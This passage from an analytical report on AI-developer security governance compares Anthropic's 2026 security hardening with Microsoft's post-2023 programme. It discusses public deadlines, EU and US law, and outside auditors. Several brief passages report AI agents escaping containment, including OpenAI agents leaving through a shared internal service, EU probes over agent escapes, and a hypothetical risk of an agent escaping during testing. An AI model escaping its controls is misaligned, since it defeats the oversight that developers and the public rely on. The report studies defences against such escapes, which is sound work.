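The date is also late by Anthropic's own timeline. The company thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it told investors in November 2026 that it had already met its threshold for automated research. The improvements are due more than seven months after that statement. However, Anthropic began speeding up the work in the spring, so it may have finished many of them by now.

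### The hardening of April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Where necessary, this took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its protection. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using AI agents on a scale that existing access rules and monitoring weren't built for, and new infrastructure was appearing too fast for a security team of fixed size to keep up.

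The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Every team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had met them by early summer.

If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, three months' work by 150 of them costs $15 million, before counting the delayed features. The hardening is therefore strong evidence that an AI company will sometimes slow its main business for the sake of security. Anthropic lists these results:

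- fewer people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default
- internal services that must verify each other's identity before communicating
- the retirement of old configurations and shared internal services
- tighter isolation of the environments in which programs run
- closer monitoring of individual machines

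The first two closely resemble Larkfield's tasks A and C. The fourth looks wise in hindsight, since OpenAI's agents later escaped through a shared internal service. But Anthropic gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many accounts lost standing access.

Engineers who would rather build features have a reason to finish security work if they can't go back to features until it passes a test, whereas an ordinary deadline gives them a reason to leave it unfinished. These exit criteria also give them a reason to argue for an easy test, and Anthropic hasn't given examples of its criteria.

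An order from the top can also leave something out. The hardening left out evaluations, so the 150 engineers assigned to it were unlikely to fix a problem there.

The public roadmap probably did not prompt the decision to start. The list of improvements had been a public goal since February, with a deadline of July 2027. Anthropic accelerated the work about 15 months before that deadline, and it cites the new model, the agents and the infrastructure as its reasons. The list may still have helped after that decision, because the company already knew much of what it wanted the reassigned engineers to do.

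### Microsoft after the 2023 intrusion

Microsoft planned to retire a signing key in March 2021 but postponed this because it had unexpected trouble strengthening the systems around the key. Its email service continued to accept digital passes signed with the key as proof of a user's identity. In May 2023, hackers linked to China used the key to forge such passes and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

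A second flaw had made the theft possible by letting the key work for more than the consumer accounts it was meant for. But if Microsoft's systems had stopped accepting the key on schedule, the forged passes shouldn't have worked for any account. That task was more than two years late when the attack began.

The board, a group of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, found that the intrusion was preventable. It blamed a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and rigorous risk management. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan with specific timelines and hold senior officers accountable for it. It also recommended that the company consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

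Microsoft is doing this work under its Secure Future Initiative, which has six areas of engineering work divided into 28 objectives. Deputy security chiefs are responsible for different parts of the company, and Microsoft keeps a central risk register. In 2025 it added deputies for suppliers, for business functions and for compliance with EU security law. Each employee also has a security priority that counts in performance reviews, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*.

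By April 2025, Microsoft had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months to security work, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). In February 2026, it put the figure at 35,000 (Microsoft, 2026).

The link to executives' pay is much weaker. In the financial year ending June 2025, security determined 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus, according to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025). The independent directors scored his security work at 140% of target, out of a possible 200%. His target bonus was $7.5 million, so the security part paid about $1.05 million instead of $750,000.

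Security made up about 1.25% of Nadella's target pay of $60 million. Most of the rest was a stock award with a target value of $50 million, and its size depended on revenue growth and on how Microsoft's shares performed against other large companies. If he delayed a major cloud product to fix a security problem, he could lose more through the award than a perfect security score would bring him. A serious breach could hurt the share price, so the award gives him some reason to care about security, but only about failures that investors notice.

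### How far Microsoft has got

Microsoft's public figures allow a rough comparison between two dates. They come from Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), with details from other company pages:

| Measure | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives that have reached their target | 0 | 3 |
| Objectives nearing completion | 5 | 3 |
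| Objectives with significant progress | 12 | 12 |
| Users and devices with phishing-resistant login | 99.6% | 99.97% |
| Isolation of passwords and keys between environments | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Rules for detecting attacks | More than 250 | More than 350 |

Microsoft had made at least significant progress on 17 objectives in November and on 18 eight months later. If it still has 28 objectives, ten haven't reached that stage more than two years after the board's report. That pace may be reasonable for a company with decades of old systems to repair, but it means even 34,000 engineers can't finish such work quickly.

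When coverage is close to 100%, a small rise can close most of the remaining gap. The share of users and devices without the stronger login fell from 0.4% to 0.03%, a drop of more than nine-tenths. A high percentage can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company now stops 83% of its software pipelines, the automated systems that build its products, from fetching packages from unapproved sources. An attacker could still try to get a tampered package into the other 17%.

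In November, Microsoft had described a similar control on packages as about 89% complete. The drop to 83% could mean that protection got worse, that Microsoft found more pipelines or that it now measures something different, and an outsider can't tell which. Microsoft warns on the same page that objectives "might shift over time". The page describes progress on each objective but gives no target dates, so readers can't count how many are late. Anthropic's roadmap is better on target dates, although Microsoft publishes many more figures about the work.

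Microsoft calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects this claim because the company didn't halt development of its main software, which it had done for a security programme 22 years earlier. Anthropic did more by that test in April 2026, though only for a few months. By contrast, Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reported seeing Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security. He had served on the board and knew the evidence, but he wrote within weeks of the board's report, too early to judge the results.

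It isn't clear how much of this effort the board caused. The intrusion had embarrassed Microsoft in front of some of its most important customers, and the company might have done as much without a public review. There is clearer evidence that outside pressure helped get a much smaller task done. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. In November it admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct it until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

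Microsoft left a web page uncorrected for four months, though correcting it takes far less work than replacing old login systems. The delay is also a reason for caution about the company's progress figures. The initiative's leaders say that staff carefully verify the figures before publication, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*, but those staff also work for Microsoft.

### Goals that a company can change

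The strongest criticism of public goals is that the company can rewrite them. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy that includes the roadmap "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and points out that the roadmap is fully subject to change. Some of the record supports this. Anthropic postponed the isolated-network deadline when it clashed with more urgent work, then counted the goal as complete without the physical controls. It also retired another goal it had only partly met.

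Anthropic can fairly answer that it made these changes in public and gave reasons. It postponed the May deadline to do other security work, and keeping the original date would have kept staff on a long-range study while a new and valuable model needed protection. The company then finished by the new date. This is a good defence of that decision, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would keep to the goals if they conflicted with a profitable product, because none of the published changes involved an open choice between the two.

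One of Anthropic's goals concerned data retention. The company promises many customers that it won't keep their data, which makes misuse harder to detect, but keeping more data could cost it business. Anthropic finished its internal report on the question and then decided not to set another public goal. It said that it was already working on a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". That may be true, but if internal processes are enough for a question that affects customers, it is less clear why other goals need to be public.

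Anthropic's main evidence for the forcing function is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it says worked well in preparing the ASL-3 protections. But under that policy, the release of Claude Opus 4 depended on those protections, so staff who wanted to release it had a reason to help finish the security work. Missing a roadmap goal doesn't delay any release. The ASL-3 example is therefore good evidence that making a release depend on security gets the work done, but much weaker evidence that announcing a date does.

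A company that controls both a release requirement and the test for it can always make either one easier. Anthropic, for example, narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 covers in the same month that it activated the standard. But a company has to make such a change before the release, while employees still have time to object.

Public goals can still help a little. An employee who opposes a postponement can point to the published date, and the managers who want to postpone have to write down a reason that customers and critics will read. This makes a goal harder to drop quietly, though the added pressure probably won't outweigh $2 million a month in sales.

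Larkfield could use the stronger method for task A. The head of research can borrow the engineers, but her new model can't begin training on the cluster until the hired tester has tried and failed to copy the dummy weight file, so postponing the task would delay her own project. It would also mean accepting R1, the risk that a researcher copies the weights, for another three months. R1 is estimated at about $10 million a year, and only the board can accept a risk that large, so she would have to persuade people who don't depend on her model's schedule.

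### Testing whether a public date matters

Anthropic has some evidence that would help settle the dispute. Employees and the board can see its redacted goals, but outsiders can't tell when the company misses one. Anthropic could publish how many redacted and how many public goals it met by their original dates, without describing any of them. If it met far more of the public ones, publicity probably helped. But the redacted goals may be harder, so the comparison could be misleading.

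Larkfield could run a fairer test by choosing at random which deadlines to publish, because managers would otherwise publish the ones they expected to meet. Suppose it has 40 tasks of similar size, publishes the deadlines of 20 and keeps the other 20 internal. If it finishes 16 of the tasks with published deadlines on time and 10 of the others, publishing seems to have helped. If publishing made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would still appear about 5% of the time.

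The company should also check whether fixed problems return. Leaders of Microsoft's initiative distinguish "getting green" from "staying green" because old accounts and settings are difficult to remove and even harder to keep from coming back. If Larkfield found no accounts with standing access in March, three in June and nine in September, the deadline would have led to one successful clean-up, but the company would still need a process to prevent the accounts from returning.

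The register should also record the work that replaced each postponed task. Anthropic did this in May 2026, when it said it needed the staff for other security improvements. Larkfield's managers could defend the delays if the register showed after two years that security tasks had mostly been postponed for more urgent security tasks. If most had been postponed for work on new models, the deadlines would have had little effect, whether or not the company had published them.

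## Who should check the assessment?

Larkfield's head of security owns R2, the risk that an outsider enters the training cluster. She scored the risk, chose the security keys to reduce it, and would hire the testers who decide whether the keys work. If she reports in April that R2 has fallen by 80%, the board has only her account to rely on. AI companies mostly check themselves this way. Anthropic, for example, grades the goals on its own roadmap.

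### Reasons to leave it to the company

Larkfield's staff know things that an outsider would need months to learn, such as which old server still holds a copy of the weights. METR and Redwood's six-day investigation at OpenAI, for example, left out the earlier incidents in training.

A company can also act faster than a government. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security work in the spring of 2026, while NIST's controls for AI developers were still unfinished in the autumn. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks, as Borak reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (2026). Companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but governments can be slow. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders,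 according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

A detailed assessment would also help an attacker. Larkfield's register lists which researchers can copy the weights and which logins need only a password. When Anthropic described its planned security controls in 2024, it left out sensitive details for this reason.

An auditor could read the register in confidence, so Larkfield wouldn't have to publish it. But the auditor would then hold a list of weaknesses, perhaps for several companies, and would become a target. An evaluator with an employee's access is also another insider. Three of Anthropic's incidents came from an open sandbox at an outside testing firm. Larkfield should therefore list its auditors as a risk in the register and give them only the access they need.

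### Reasons to bring in outsiders

A company can misjudge a risk to the public even if everyone in it is honest. Larkfield's expected annual loss from R1, the risk that a researcher copies the weights, is $10 million, but the total expected loss could be $110 million if harm to outsiders is included. If a control would eliminate R1 for $15 million a year, the managers could reasonably reject it and accept the risk, even though the public would be much better off with the control.

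ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks safety is each company's own responsibility, and that a company shouldn't release a product it isn't confident in. Leaving safety to the company works best when a product harms its buyers, because they can switch to a competitor. The people who might be harmed by a model stolen from Larkfield were never its customers, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

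The companies also know less about themselves than supporters of internal judgement assume. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said they sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth break-in.

This supports having outsiders check Larkfield's facts and giving them a say in how much risk to the public is acceptable, but it doesn't mean they should design the company's controls.

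### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, as Nemko Digital explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Deciding what counts as adequate is difficult.

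The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign or else show in another way that they comply with the Act, gives more detail. Under its security commitment, a signatory states which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, and adopts measures to match. This approach is close to RAND's method. The measures include test attacks, though a signatory may substitute others that achieve the same aims.

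Under another commitment, described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must assign four roles within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. It must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Larkfield would gain little from this if its head of security both owned R2 and provided assurance about it.

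California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights, but the company decides how strong that security should be. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with this law.

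SB 53 makes it illegal to publish materially false statements about following the framework, so a company that ignores its own plan takes a legal risk. But a theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If Larkfield's weights were stolen, as in R1, without killing or injuring anyone, the company would have no duty under that definition to tell California.

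New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028.

| Law or code | What the company must do | Proof that it did the security work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce risks; secure the model adequately | When the Commission asks |
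| EU Code of Practice | Write a plan that names attackers and measures; assign responsibility | Reports to the Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan and follow it; send the state summaries of some risk assessments | No routine proof, but penalties for false statements |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a plan; report incidents | No routine proof |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Undergo an annual audit from 2028 | The audit, if the auditor examines the controls themselves |

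### The Commission's questions

The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, gained its formal powers on August 2, 2026. It sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom the Commission didn't name.

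Virkkunen said the office wanted to know how these companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The last question bears most directly on whether a company finishes its tasks.

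The office then looked into the summer's break-ins. It found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen told reporters that the office sent both companies further questions on November 6, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO, she said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

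In early December, unnamed sources said the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which is $30 million for a company with sales of $1 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

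It isn't settled how far the Act covers incidents like these. Four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the Act, say the rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The New Indian Express reports that the Commission says it can enforce them from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. This matters for R3, the agent that escapes during outside testing, because Larkfield runs those tests before it sells anything.

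The office is also small, with about 125 staff by one count and 140 by another, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported that in July the EU announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them worked on safety, the office would have about 78 safety staff for the whole industry, about half the number of people Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy in the spring.

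If a company's answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An evaluation could show what a thief would be able to do with the model, but not how hard the model is to steal.

### Reviewers and evaluators whom companies invite

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months and lets outside parties review them. According to Anthropic, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power since April 2026 to request such a review and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, so they have less reason than its managers to prefer a friendly reviewer.

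A review can produce an unwelcome result, as when METR found in February that one of Anthropic's risk ratings lacked adequate support. But reviews can be narrow. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 covered whether the model could speed up AI research, not whether it was aligned. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR wasn't paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

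Embedded evaluators would see much more because they work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model in training, follow decisions about it and question staff. On September 18, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as its first such evaluator. OpenAI has promised similar access.

Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to look for blind spots and to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Such an evaluator could have noticed that nobody was checking the outside firm's sandbox. But the company concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report what they find. An evaluator who finds a serious fault might therefore have no agreed way to tell the public.

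### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds.

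Accenture doesn't meet the second condition, because a damaging report on Claude could reduce sales by the evaluators' colleagues. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture says the two companies have also launched a security product together.

Accenture does have experience of how businesses use AI. It also has a similar partnership with OpenAI, as Constellation Research noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it has little reason to favour either company, but it has a commercial reason to be gentle with both.

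An evaluator with no ties may be hard to find. Anthropic is discussing a role for METR, which would pay for the work itself. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks question its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. A pooled fund would solve part of the problem. If several companies paid into it and someone else assigned the evaluators, no company could threaten to hire a more agreeable evaluator.

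The White House accord of September 29, 2026, does not settle who should check a company's risk assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

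### What an auditor can verify

An auditor who checks whether Larkfield has dealt with R1 could do any of these things:

| What the auditor does | What would satisfy the auditor | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the documents | A policy that forbids standing access to the weights | Nobody follows the policy |
| Inspects the control | No account has standing access, and the approval system is switched on | A forgotten copy of the weights on another server |
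| Attempts an attack | A hired tester fails to copy a dummy weight file in two weeks | A route that only a better attacker would find |

An inspection can miss problems if the auditor looks only at a sample. Suppose Larkfield has 2,000 accounts and five still have standing access. An auditor who picks 100 at random has about a 23% chance of finding at least one of them. A search of the whole access system would find all five, provided the system is complete.

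The existing schemes mostly stay near the top of the table:

| Scheme | Documents | Controls | Test attacks on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU requests for information | Yes | As the company describes them | Only results the company supplies |
| Published plans in California and New York | Yes | No routine inspection | No |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Yes | Depends on the audit's scope | Depends on the audit's scope |
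| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Yes, including some non-public material | Depends on the access given | Not the main purpose |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Probably, with an employee's access | Not among Accenture's announced tasks |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |

Accenture's announced work includes attacks on models and tests of their safeguards. These would show whether someone can get Claude to give dangerous help, but not whether someone can steal its weights.

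Anthropic has a certificate for ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and it hires independent assessors to examine its cybersecurity. The certificate is evidence of an orderly management system, but a company with such a system could still have weights that are easy to copy. Outsiders learn even less from public documents, such as the safety policies that SaferAI scored.

### Dividing the work at Larkfield

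Larkfield's own staff, who know the systems best, could rank the risks and design the controls, and outsiders could test the results. For R2, the testers should report to a board committee instead of the head of security. She could correct factual errors in their report but not change its conclusions.

Testers who want next year's contract may not try very hard to embarrass Larkfield. Larkfield could offer them a $200,000 bonus for copying the dummy weight file, much as companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their software. The researchers' letter would rightly rule out such a bonus for an embedded evaluator, since an evaluator who earns more by finding faults may exaggerate them. The risk of exaggeration is smaller for the testers, because they either have the file or they don't. Larkfield could pay them the bonus and pay a fixed fee to the evaluator who decides what the result means.

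The full report would go to the board and, on request, to regulators. The public version could leave out the routes the testers tried, but it should state how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and which systems they weren't allowed to touch. Attackers would learn little from those facts, but customers could tell whether "independently tested" meant that the testers attacked the server holding the model weights or only read the company's policies.
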